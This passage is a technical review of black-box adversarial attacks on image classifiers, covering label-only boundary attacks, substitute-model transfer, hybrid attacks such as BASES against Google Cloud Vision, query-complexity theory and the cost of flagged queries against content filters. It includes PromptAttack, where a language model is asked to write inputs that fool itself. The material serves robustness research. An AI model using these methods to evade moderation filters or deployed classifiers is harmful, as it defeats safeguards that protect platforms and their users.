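Suppose the attacker is at (0.25, 1, 1) and tests small steps along (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 1). The labels are A, B, B and A. Reversing the first and last directions and averaging all four gives an estimate of (−0.75, 0.25, −0.25). The direction that leads most steeply into B is (−2, 1, −0.5), so the attacker has found the correct sign of every coordinate from labels alone. HopSkipJump then takes a large step along the estimate, halving it until the result is misclassified. A step to (−0.35, 1.2, 0.8) gives B. A binary search between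 this point and the original ends at (0.325, 1.1, 0.9). This round reduces the distance to the original from 0.75 to 0.69, and the minimum is 0.65.

An attacker who sees only labels loses little information per query compared with one who sees scores. If the boundary is flat and the random directions follow a normal distribution, the cosine between the estimate and the true perpendicular is roughly 0.8√(n/d), where n is the number of directions, d is the number of coordinates, and n is much smaller than d. With scores, the cosine would be √(n/d), so the label-only attacker needs about 1.6 times as many directions for the same accuracy. Finding the boundary again after every step adds only a few more queries.

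### Treating the distance as a score

An attacker can also turn the original problem, finding the smallest change that satisfies a yes-or-no condition, into one that resembles the score-based search. Each direction from the original input defines a ray, and a binary search along that ray finds the distance to the boundary. The attacker then looks for the direction with the shortest distance. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes this reformulation.

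The distance is useful because, unlike the label, it usually changes gradually with the direction. In the three-weight example, the boundary is 0.75 away along (−1, 0, 0). Tilting the ray slightly, to (−1, 0.2, 0), shortens the distance to 0.70, and tilting it the other way, to (−1, −0.2, 0), lengthens it to 0.85. The attacker can therefore use the distance like a score, but has to work it out from several labels.

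Cheng and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 with an attack called OPT. It tilts the current ray in several random directions, measures the new distance each time, and averages the tilts, weighted by how much each one shortened the distance. To choose how far to turn the ray, it doubles the step until the distance stops falling, which requires more measurements. With a tolerance of 0.001 on an interval of length 1, each measurement takes about ten labels, so OPT soon uses a large number of them.

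Their next attack, Sign-OPT, replaces most of these measurements with single queries. It moves the current distance along the tilted ray and queries the label there. If the classifier is wrong at that point, the boundary along the new ray must be closer. In the example, the point 0.75 along (−1, 0.2, 0) gets the label B, so the tilt helps. The query gives the sign of the change in distance but not its size. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Sign-OPT typically averages 200 such signs to reduce the noise. That takes 200 queries, while measuring 200 distances would take about 2,000.

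Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump both average random directions, using labels to set each direction's sign. Sign-OPT applies its random changes to the ray, while HopSkipJump applies them to the point on the boundary.

### Flipping the signs of blocks

RayS, another attack from 2020, is for ℓ∞ budgets and doesn't estimate a gradient. It considers only directions in which every coordinate moves by the same amount, up or down, so each direction is a list of +1s and −1s. RayS begins with all +1s and flips the signs one block at a time, first the whole image, then each half, then each quarter and so on. After each flip, it uses one query to check whether the classifier is still wrong at the current distance. If so, it keeps the flip and finds the new, shorter distance by binary search. If not, it undoes the flip.

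On the three-weight classifier, the direction (1, 1, 1) never reaches B. Flipping all three signs gives (−1, −1, −1), which reaches the boundary at a distance of 1. RayS then tries flipping the coordinates one by one. It rejects the first flip because (1, −1, −1) leads away from the boundary. It accepts the second because (−1, 1, −1) gives B at distance 1, and a binary search shortens the distance to 0.43. It rejects the third flip and so ends with (−1, 1, −1), the best possible ℓ∞ direction, without estimating the size of any weight.

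The blocks help for the same reason as the tiles and squares in score-based attacks, and the limits are similar. RayS never systematically revisits earlier decisions, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that it fails to reach very small changes. With enough queries, HopSkipJump finds smaller changes than RayS does.

### How many queries these attacks take

Debenedetti and colleagues ran untargeted versions of all five attacks on the same ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs. They recorded how many queries each attack made before its median change shrank to a fixed size. The table also shows the share of each attack's queries used to measure distances; the rest were single checks.

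| Change to reach | Attack | Median total queries | Share spent on measuring distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance 10 | OPT | 9,731 | 98% |
| ℓ2 distance 10 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 0% |
| ℓ2 distance 10 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 23% |
| ℓ2 distance 10 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 7% |
| ℓ∞ distance 8/255 | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 8% |
| ℓ∞ distance 8/255 | RayS | 328 | 64% |

An ℓ2 distance of 10 is a fairly generous target. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, it changes each colour value by 6 or 7 steps out of 255. The Boundary Attack therefore needed only a few thousand queries here, but over a million when Brendel and colleagues ran it until it stopped improving.

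Among the three attacks that estimate gradients, the total number of queries falls as the share of distance measurements falls. An exact distance gives more information than a sign, but not ten times as much. RayS is an exception because it measures a distance only after a flip has succeeded. These totals count all queries equally, but flagged queries may be worse for an attacker than others. In that case, a slower line search that approaches the boundary from the permitted side can be better than binary search.

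### Newer attacks and better starting points

Several attacks have appeared since that comparison. *TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), short for "Two-third Bridge Attack", improves the step that follows the estimate of the boundary's perpendicular. The perpendicular would be the best direction if the boundary were flat, but real boundaries curve, so turning the ray too far towards it can make the distance to the boundary longer again. TtBA mixes the current direction with the perpendicular and uses binary search to find the mixing weight at which the distance returns to its current value. It then uses two thirds of that weight. This fraction was found empirically; if the distance fell and rose symmetrically as the weight increased, the shortest distance would be at half that weight.

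TtBA also detects when the search has settled in a local optimum, where every small turn makes things worse but a better direction exists elsewhere. Brendel and colleagues had seen signs of this problem when ten runs of their attack on one image ended at two different solutions. Wang and colleagues tested TtBA on five image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and report that it outperformed earlier attacks on most of them.

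Liu and colleagues' attack, DPAttack, aims to start the search closer to the boundary. RayS starts from a uniform brightening of the image, and many other attacks start from noise or an unrelated photograph. Liu and colleagues found that these starting points are far from the boundary. On ResNet-50, the median ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.53 for RayS's starting direction, 0.34 for normally distributed noise, and 0.069 for DPAttack's starting direction, which is not far above a typical budget of 0.05.

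DPAttack builds this direction without any queries. It cuts the original image into small blocks, breaks each block into waves of different frequencies, and records how much each frequency varies from block to block. It then generates random noise with the same variation, converts it back into pixels and keeps only the signs, which produces a pattern of light and dark patches whose texture matches the image. The method assumes that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary photographs, which the measurements only partly support. On ResNet-50, sensitivity correlated strongly with variation for colour (0.91 and 0.96) but not for brightness (0.03). The short starting distances are better evidence for the method than this explanation is.

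DPAttack then flips signs much as RayS does, but it treats each run of equal signs in the pattern as a unit. This reduces 150,528 coordinates to between about 6,000 and 20,000 units, depending on the size of the blocks. RayS instead cuts the image into equal blocks, which often split a patch in two or join patches that need opposite signs.

Liu and colleagues tested untargeted versions of the attacks on a ResNet-50, using 200 ImageNet photographs and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. ADBA, the strongest of the earlier attacks in this test, is a version of RayS that compares two flips at a time instead of measuring the distance for each. The table gives the attack success rate for four query budgets.

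| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| TtBA | 0.0% | 7.5% | 32.5% | 67.5% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

DPAttack's advantage is largest with few queries and nearly gone by 1,000. With a limit of 3,000 queries, it succeeded on every image and averaged 180. Square Attack, which uses the classifier's scores, averaged 73 on the same type of network with the same perturbation budget. The gap between label-only and score-based attacks is now small on this test, although the two attacks used different photographs.

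Larger models take more queries to attack. Liu and colleagues also attacked a version of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, using photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions. With a limit of 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 78.5% of these images and RayS on 51.0%. DPAttack reached 100% only with a limit of 40,000.

The low figures for HopSkipJump and TtBA deserve some caution. Debenedetti and colleagues found that HopSkipJump brought half of their images within 8/255 (0.031) after 3,591 queries. In Liu and colleagues' test, it succeeded on only 23% after 3,000 queries, even though the perturbation budget was looser. Debenedetti and colleagues used some improved settings from later work, which may account for part of the difference. TtBA's results come from a competitor's ℓ∞ test, and Liu and colleagues themselves note that attacks based on estimated gradients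 struggle with ℓ∞ budgets. The figures for RayS agree much better across research groups, so the lead of the sign-flipping attacks in ℓ∞ looks solid.

### Reaching a particular class

Sign-flipping is weaker in targeted attacks because few directions lead to one particular class out of a thousand, while almost any direction eventually leads to some wrong label. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave RayS 10,000 queries to find a direction that reached a randomly chosen ImageNet class at any distance, and it failed in all 1,000 trials.

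GuidedRay starts from a picture of the target class and takes the sign of its difference from the original at each coordinate, which gives a direction made of +1s and −1s. This discards the size of each difference, so the direction may miss the target class. In a separate test on ImageNet, about 10% of such directions reached the target class somewhere along the ray, compared with 0.5% of directions made from a picture of some other class. GuidedRay therefore makes many variants of the picture by rotating, cropping or recolouring it or adding noise, and uses one query to test a single point along each resulting ray. As soon as a point gets the target label, the attack switches to RayS's block flips to shorten the distance from the original.

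A varied set of directions is more likely to contain one that works, because similar directions tend to fail together. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 directions made from target-class pictures. At least one direction worked in 73% of the sets whose directions were nearly alike and in 98% of the sets whose directions were very different, although individual directions succeeded almost equally often (38% and 40%).

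In their main test, Yuan and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images from each of three collections. Each attack was limited to 5,000 queries and had one picture of the target class. On ImageNet, with a DenseNet-121 network and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of images, HopSkipJump on 35.5% and RayS on none. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, GuidedRay reached 81.0% and the next best attack, Bounce, 69.5%. Extra pictures of the target class helped more than the choice of attack. With 30 pictures, GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose to 77.4%. The ImageNet budget is very loose, though, because it lets each colour value change by up to 51 steps out of 255, which people can easily see.

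GuidedRay performed about the same as RayS in untargeted attacks on ImageNet. Both succeeded on 67.6% of images with a budget of 0.03 and 1,000 queries. This is consistent with the gains from DPAttack's starting directions, because untargeted GuidedRay draws its directions from plain noise, which Liu and colleagues had found to be a poor place to start.

*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) also focuses on the first few hundred queries of a targeted attack. Its method, TEA, starts with an image from the target class and uses the edges in that image to guide changes that bring it closer to the original image while keeping the target label. With small query budgets, TEA used nearly 70% fewer queries than earlier attacks. Its output can also serve as the starting point for an attack that follows the decision boundary.

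### The limit set by 8-bit images

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker can place an input as close to the boundary as they like. This is true in the laboratory, where the test program passes decimal numbers straight to the network. A real service usually takes ordinary image files, which store each colour value in 8 bits as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step is 1/255, or about 0.004. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that many attacks search with a tolerance of about 0.001, roughly a quarter of that step.

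Rounding hides the small differences the search depends on. Suppose the three-weight service accepted only multiples of 0.5. The shortest distances at which the attacker could get the label B would be 1, 1.5 and 3 instead of 0.75, 1.5 and 3. The first weight would then seem to be 1.5 times as large as the second, when it is twice as large. RayS has the same problem with images. Within a budget of 8/255, there are only eight possible distances, and a flip counts as progress only if it shortens the distance by a whole step, so several flips that each help a little may all look useless.

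Rounding to 8-bit values can also erase the small test steps of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack. A change spread evenly over the 150,528 coordinates of a valid image survives rounding only if its ℓ2 length reaches about 0.76. The final changes that Brendel and colleagues reported on ResNet-50 averaged about a twelfth of an 8-bit step per colour value, so saving those images as 8-bit files would probably erase most of the change.

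An attacker can adapt by searching only over valid images, but this requires larger changes. Debenedetti and colleagues did this with RayS when they attacked a commercial image filter, setting the tolerance to 1/255. The filter was much harder to evade than their laboratory models, and they suspected rounding was the reason. Query counts from tests with unrounded inputs are therefore probably too low for a service that accepts only image files.

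## Starting from a substitute model

An attacker without a copy of the target can often get a model that makes similar mistakes. They can do most of the search on this substitute, where each trial takes only computing time, and then query the target to check or refine the result. This works only to the extent that adversarial examples transfer from the substitute to the target.

### Training a substitute on the target's labels

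Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the target itself to train the substitute. Their attack needs only labels:

1. Collect a small set of plausible inputs, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit.
2. Have the target label them, and train a substitute network on the answers.
3. For each input in the set, add a new one by moving every coordinate by 0.1 in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the target's label.
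4. Have the target label the new inputs, retrain the substitute on the enlarged set, and repeat from step 3.
5. Make adversarial examples with the substitute's gradients and send them to the target.

The third step directs queries to places where the substitute's output is changing and more labels would help most. Papernot and colleagues also tried training substitutes on random noise, but the substitutes didn't learn from it, probably because noise looks nothing like real digits.

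For their main test, they uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company whose service trained classifiers automatically, and attacked the classifier it returned without knowing its design. They trained a substitute starting from 150 images, then used it to alter digits with Goodfellow and colleagues' sign-following attack at ε = 0.3. The target misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits, or 78.72% when the substitute's training started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. The training set doubled in each of six rounds, so the 150-image version used 9,600 labels and the trackpad version used 6,400. One substitute was enough to alter 10,000 digits, which works out to less than one query per digit.

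Classifiers trained through Amazon's and Google's services were no harder to fool. With 800 queries and a logistic regression as the substitute, the attack fooled Amazon's classifier on 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's on 88.94%. Amazon's classifier was also a logistic regression, which probably helped the attack.

The substitute doesn't have to be accurate. The two substitutes in the MetaMind test classified only 81% and 67% of ordinary digits correctly, compared with 95% for the target. In a test on traffic signs, a substitute with 60% accuracy produced adversarial examples that transferred at least as well as those from substitutes with 71%. This may be because a substitute can get the target's weights wrong and still produce a successful attack. For the three-weight classifier, a substitute with the weights 1.5, −1.2 and −0.1 has the wrong size for every weight and the wrong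 sign for the third. But its signs match those of the rough gradient estimate that reached the target's boundary at ε = 0.6, so an attack using them would reach the boundary at the same ε.

These are early results on easy images, and ε = 0.3 lets every pixel move by almost a third of its range. For ordinary photographs, attackers can usually download a substitute instead of training one. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) counted 56 ImageNet classifiers in one free software library. They also noted that updating substitutes with the target's outputs had improved earlier attacks only slightly.

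### Why adversarial examples transfer

Two networks with different designs and weights can make the same mistakes, for no obvious reason. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) list ten theories of why this happens and point out that researchers tested most of them with large perturbation budgets and undefended targets.

Some theories concern the geometry of the models. Networks trained for the same task may have similar decision boundaries or gradients, so a step that lowers the margin on one also lowers it on the other. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their substitutes and targets were correlated. Other theories concern the training data. Photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that correlate with the labels. Networks trained on similar photographs may all learn to rely on these patterns, and a change that disrupts the patterns would then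 mislead all of the networks.

A newer explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Changing the input to affect one concept then disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) showed in small synthetic settings that this overlap is enough to produce adversarial examples. Models trained on similar data also developed similar patterns of interference, which would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

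These explanations are compatible, since similar data could lead to similar overlaps, which could lead to similar gradients. One experiment suggests that networks share their responses to inputs more than their internal workings. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared changes to the image with changes made directly to a network's internal values. The image changes fooled new classifiers about as often as the original ones, or slightly less often, while the internal changes mostly failed to transfer. Factors other than shared data also matter. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that, among detectors of AI-generated faces and other fakes, a shared base network mattered more for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another.

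An attack can also fit its substitute too closely. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks transfer attacks with ε = 16/255. Adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50 by repeatedly following the sign of its gradient fooled that network 99.6% of the time, but they fooled VGG-16 only 36.5% of the time and a vision transformer (ViT), which has a very different design, only 7.5%. Averaging the gradient over several points raised the rates to 84.7% on VGG-16 and 25.2% on the ViT.

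In *StyLess*, Liang and Xiao (2023) trace part of the problem to style (colours, textures and lighting). As an attack proceeds, it increasingly exploits how one particular network handles style. They therefore attack ten restyled variants of the substitute along with the original, so that the attack gains less from any one network's quirks.

### Why a chosen wrong class transfers less well

An untargeted attack transfers if the change found on the substitute also makes the target return any class other than the original. For a targeted attack to transfer, the target must return the specific class the attacker chose. Suppose both models give a photograph the logits 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. The attacker finds a change that gives 1, 2 and 2.5 on the substitute, so its label becomes fox. The same change might give 1.5, 2 and 1.5 on the target, which then returns dog, so the attack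 succeeds if the attacker wanted any wrong label but fails if the attacker wanted fox.

Wang and colleagues tested four attacks designed to make a classifier output a chosen class, again using a ResNet-50 as the substitute but with 300 steps per image instead of 10. The attacks made VGG-16 output the chosen class on 6% to 64% of images, and the ViT on 1% to 23%. L2T, which was not designed for targeted attacks, did better than all four, succeeding on 80.5% of images against VGG-16 and 41.5% against the ViT.

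Some newer results look much stronger but come from a different task. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) uses three versions of CLIP as substitutes to make one picture resemble another to a model, and reports over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. These systems answer in free text, which can match the intended picture loosely, whereas a targeted attack on a classifier has to produce one particular class out of, say, a thousand.

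### Letting the target choose among substitutes

An image that fools several models is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, an attack made on ResNet-50 alone fooled a Swin transformer on 28.1% of images, and one made on four convolutional networks together fooled it on 65.3%. An attack on several models normally gives them equal weight, although some will resemble the target more than others. Cai and colleagues' attack, BASES, adjusts the weights using the target's scores.

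BASES has an inner and an outer search. The inner search runs on the attacker's computer. Given weights w₁, …, w₂₀ for 20 substitutes, it follows gradients to find the change δ, within the perturbation budget, that minimises

w₁L₁(x + δ) + … + w₂₀L₂₀(x + δ)

Here Lᵢ measures how far substitute i is from giving the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The outer search looks for better weights:

1. Give every substitute the weight 1/20, generate the altered image, and query the target. Stop if the attack has succeeded.
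2. Otherwise pick one substitute and make two new sets of weights, one with its weight raised and one with it lowered. Rescale each set to add up to 1.
3. Generate an altered image from each set and query both.
4. Keep the weights whose image brought the target closer to the wanted answer, and move on to the next substitute.

The attacker therefore searches over 20 weights instead of an image's 150,528 coordinates, and almost every set of weights already produces an image that fools many models. In targeted attacks on VGG-19 with ε = 16/255, BASES succeeded on 95.9% of images with an average of 3.0 queries. TREMBA, an earlier hybrid that searches the internal code of an image generator, succeeded on 89.2% with an average of 92 queries.

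Much of this success comes from the substitutes alone. The first query, which weighted the substitutes equally, already fooled VGG-19 on 54% of images, and adjusting the weights raised this to 96% within 50 queries. The laboratory targets were also similar to the substitutes. All the models were trained on ImageNet, and the 20 substitutes included two other VGG networks. The attack did considerably worse with only four substitutes.

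BASES also works against a service that returns only labels. Cai and colleagues ran the search against VGG-19, saved the images it generated, and tried them one by one on other classifiers. The attack succeeded almost every time on most of them. On a large vision transformer, which resembled few of the substitutes, the success rate rose from 18% with the first image to 63% as they tried more.

The test of BASES on Google Cloud Vision is more realistic because the researchers knew neither the model nor its full list of labels. They took 100 photographs that the service classified correctly and let the attack change each colour value by up to 12 out of 255. BASES succeeded on 91% of the photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries per image.

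An attack counted as a success if it changed the top label to any other label. The service usually returns about ten labels, which can overlap in meaning, so a photograph of a dog would count if "dog" dropped to second place behind "mammal". That change might not affect a filter that uses the whole list or groups related labels. The test was also untargeted, so the 91% doesn't measure how often an attacker could get a label of their choice. Other tests on the same service use stricter criteria.

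The attack uses more computing time to reduce the number of queries. Generating one query took about 18 seconds with 20 substitutes on a 2018 graphics card, compared with 2.4 seconds with four. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this kind of computation by using different substitutes at different steps, so that the attack draws on many models but runs only a few at a time.

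### When the substitutes don't match the target

A hybrid attack can only try candidate mistakes generated from its substitutes. Djilani and colleagues ran BASES with ten ordinary substitutes and a perturbation budget of 4/255. It fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 81% of images, but only 2.8% when the same network had been trained on adversarial examples. Square Attack, which uses no substitute, fooled the defended network on 16% of images.

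Replacing the ordinary substitutes with defended ones raised BASES's success on a strongly defended Swin transformer from 1.3% to 12.6%, but cut its success on the undefended ResNet-50 from 81% to 18%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests this happens because defended classifiers of the same family are sensitive to many of the same pixels. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues more generally that robust models make better substitutes. The strength of the defence may explain part of the disagreement, since Djilani and colleagues contrast their highly robust substitutes with the mildly robust ones in earlier work. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained could include both ordinary and defended substitutes and weight them according to the target's answers.

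### Newer hybrids

The simplest hybrid uses a transferred example as the starting point for a query attack. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) did this with a label-only attack that flips signs at random. With a ResNet-50 as the target and ε = 16/255, a starting point made with CLIP cut the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350. The median with this starting point was 12 queries, and the much higher average suggests that a bad starting point still leads to a long search.

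Prior-OPT, the attack in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, uses substitutes throughout the search. Like Sign-OPT, it turns a ray to find a shorter distance to the boundary. It takes one candidate turn from the substitute's gradient and builds another by combining many random turns, each tested with a single query. It then measures by binary search how much each candidate shortens the distance on the target and weights the candidates by the results, so a misleading substitute gets little weight.

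On ResNet-101, the average ℓ2 change after 1,000 queries was 37.2 for Sign-OPT, 18.4 for Prior-OPT with one substitute and 15.6 with five. Substitutes again helped more when their architecture resembled the target's. Against a ViT, a ResNet-50 substitute lowered the average only from 51.1 to 42.8, but adding ConViT, another transformer, brought it down to 26.5. SQBA, an older hybrid, reached 12.9 after 1,000 queries with ConViT alone. After 10,000 queries, though, Prior-OPT with both substitutes was ahead, at 3.6 compared with 4.5 for SQBA.

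Targeted attacks gained much less. After 1,000 queries against the ViT, Prior-OPT with both substitutes was only slightly ahead of Sign-OPT, and after 20,000 it was behind (12.7 against 8.3). A ray that reaches the chosen class on the target model may reach a different class on the substitute, or none, so information from the substitute is often about the wrong boundary.

Two attacks from 2026 extend the idea of using the target's answers to guide how the substitutes are used. *ARMOR* (2026) mixes three ready-made perturbations and scores each mixture by both the target's answer and how well the mixture fools the substitutes. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) first probes a model that takes both images and text to find which regions of the image affect its answers, then concentrates the search over substitutes on those regions.

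An attacker can still rely on queries alone, without a substitute. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* describes an attack that searches inside an image generator. Using up to 720 queries per image, it reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 12.1%. The best attack that used only transfer, with no queries to the target, reduced it to 17.7%. Neither attack had to stay within a small ε.

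### Asking a language model to fool itself

When the classifier is a language model, the attacker can ask it to write the adversarial example. Xu and colleagues introduced an attack of this kind, PromptAttack, in 2023 and tested it on language tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative.

In PromptAttack, the attacker writes a prompt containing the original sentence and its correct label, and requests a new sentence that keeps the meaning but makes the model give a different label. The attacker also specifies a type of edit, such as adding a typo, replacing a word with a synonym or rephrasing the sentence. A filter discards results that differ too much from the original. The attacker then submits the new sentence as an ordinary input and checks whether the model misclassifies it. Xu and colleagues found that PromptAttack fooled Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 more often than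 existing collections of adversarial sentences did. Sometimes adding an emoji was enough to change GPT-3.5's answer.

The model acts as its own substitute here by generating wording that seems likely to mislead a classifier, without computing its gradients or looking up its decision boundary. The attacker still needs a query to find out whether the wording works. Text has no natural equivalent of ε. A small edit can reverse the meaning of a review, in which case the new label is correct and the attack has failed. The measured success rate therefore depends on how strict the filter is. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are several generations old, so their rates are weak evidence of how often current models would be misled by their own edits.

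## How many queries an attack needs and what they cost

The query counts given so far, from about three per image to over a million, come from experiments. Theory can't yet predict the count for a neural network, but it helps explain why some classifiers take more queries to attack than others. The consequences of querying also matter. An image service may charge a tenth of a cent per query, whereas a social network may suspend an account that uploads a handful of forbidden pictures.

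### Searching for the cheapest undetected input

The first theory came from spam filtering. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) considered a spammer who has one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and an ideal message that makes the best sales pitch. Each change from the ideal has a cost. They asked whether the spammer can find an undetected message whose cost is at most k times the lowest possible for an undetected message, using a polynomial number of queries. This means that the number grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and the length of the classifier's description. The spammer sees only labels, but knows which features the filter uses and what each change costs, and can build a message with any combination of features.

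The answer is yes for linear classifiers with continuous features, for any k above 1. The spammer changes the blocked message one feature at a time until it matches the message that gets through. The label must flip along the way, and the feature whose change flips it has a nonzero weight. A binary search on that feature finds the boundary. A search along each of the other features then gives that feature's relative weight, much as in the three-weight example.

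Lowd and Meek measure cost as a weighted sum of the changes to the features, so the spammer needs to change only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost. If every coordinate in the three-weight example has the same cost, the lowest-cost attack lowers the first one by 0.75 and leaves the others alone. The changes add up to 1.0 for the nearest boundary point in ℓ2 and to 1.29 for the best ℓ∞ attack. Changing a single feature is less useful for images, because a pixel value can't go outside its valid range.

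Features that can only be on or off, such as whether a word appears, are harder. A spammer can only add or remove a word, so they can't approach the boundary gradually, and they may never find two messages that differ only in that word and get different labels. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether such a pair exists is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

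If every change counts equally, the spammer can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They start from the message that gets through and undo changes one at a time, as long as the filter still accepts the result. They then try replacing any two of the remaining changes with a single new one, and stop when no replacement works. Suppose a message has to lose 6 points to get through, and the spammer has made three changes worth 2 points each. Two changes worth 3 points each would be enough, but replacing two of the 2-point changes with one 3-point change removes only 5 points, so the search stops at three changes. It can't stop at more than twice the minimum, because some replacement would still work.

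Lowd and Meek tested this method on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. A spammer who could alter 1,000 randomly chosen words needed a median of 9,000 queries, and one who could use 23,000 dictionary words needed a median of 261,000. The longest run took about 6.5 million. More than half of the messages the method found changed at most 17% more words than the minimum, and the worst changed 50% more. These figures leave out the runs that failed at the start (16% for one filter and 28% for the other) because the spammer never found a word that changed the label. Lowd and Meek chose the method because it was easy to analyse, and they expected that a spammer with some knowledge of the subject would need far fewer queries.

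*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) shows that a polynomial number of queries is also enough for any classifier, linear or not, whose blocked or permitted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. For linear classifiers, its method needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) shows that when the blocked region is convex, the attacker needs, in the worst case, at least as many queries as there are features. With fewer, there are always two classifiers that give the same answers to every query but share no near-optimal input, so the attacker can't know which input to choose.

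For a 224 by 224 colour image, that bound would be 150,528 queries, yet RayS needed a median of 328 to reach a distance of 8/255. The results don't conflict, because the bound applies to an attacker who wants a guarantee, against any classifier of this kind, that the change to the input is close to the smallest that works. An attacker with a perturbation budget only needs some input within the budget. Neither 2010 result covers neural networks, whose regions needn't be convex.

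### A lower bound from uncertainty about the boundary

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) considers an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the task, the right answers and the training algorithm. The only things the attacker doesn't know are the training examples and any random choices made in training. After querying a two-class classifier, the attacker must choose a rule for altering every possible input. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half as many errors as the best possible rule, and it has to succeed for 99% of the possible training sets.

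Each query has two possible answers, so q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers and lead the attacker to at most 2^q different rules. Let P be the largest share of the possible classifiers that any single rule can defeat. Together, the rules can defeat at most 2^q · P of them, so the attacker needs

q ≥ log₂(0.99/P)

The attacker needs at least 20 queries if no rule works on more than one in a million of the possible classifiers, but this lower bound falls to one query if a rule works on half of them. Głuch and Urbanke describe this as a link between the number of queries and the entropy of the decision boundary, which measures how much the boundary varies from one training run to another.

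The bound differs greatly between training methods. Głuch and Urbanke analysed an artificial task in which the two classes lie on two parallel line segments. They proved that if the classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example (a nearest-neighbour classifier), an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples to do almost as well as someone who knows the classifier. This is because knowing its boundary in one place helps little in finding it far away. If the boundary is instead a straight line, the attacker can locate it by finding two points on it with two binary searches, so the number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the training set.

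They also studied a simple neural network whose boundary is an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) in d dimensions. For a simplified model of this network's errors, they proved that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to d. They conjectured that the real network is at least as hard to attack, and suggested that about d² queries should be enough, since roughly d² numbers describe an ellipsoid.

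None of these results gives a usable query count for a deployed network. Lowd and Meek's guarantees cover linear classifiers. Głuch and Urbanke's examples are synthetic, and a query count proportional to d could be d/100 or 100d. Applying their general formula to an image network would require P, the share of all possible trained networks that a single rule would defeat, which nobody knows how to calculate. One altered image often fools several networks, which suggests that P may be large. If P were close to 1, the bound would be zero, which is consistent with the success of attacks that send no queries before the final input.

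### When some queries cost more than others

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that counting queries gives the wrong picture of the cost when the classifier's job is to catch forbidden content. A query is flagged if the classifier labels it as forbidden. An innocent photograph of a puppy counts as flagged if the classifier mistakes it for pornography, while a successful adversarial example doesn't. They write the cost of an attack as

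cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the number of queries and Q_flagged is the number flagged. Every query has a base cost c₀, which covers fees, bandwidth and rate limits. Each flagged query costs an extra c_flagged, for example because it brings the account closer to suspension.

Label-only attacks do badly by this measure because they keep testing both sides of the boundary. In their comparison of the five standard attacks, Debenedetti and colleagues treated each photograph's original class as the forbidden one. The share of queries flagged ranged from 50% for HopSkipJump to 84% for the Boundary Attack, with RayS at 74%.

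Score-based attacks probably get nearly all their queries flagged. They usually start from the original image and stop at the first input that gets a wrong label, so every query before the last is flagged. Square Attack's average of 73 queries on a ResNet-50 would then include 72 flagged ones. A pure transfer attack has no flagged queries during the search, though its final input may still fail. Training a substitute on the target's labels does produce flagged queries, because the substitute needs examples of forbidden content too.

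### Finding the boundary with one flagged query

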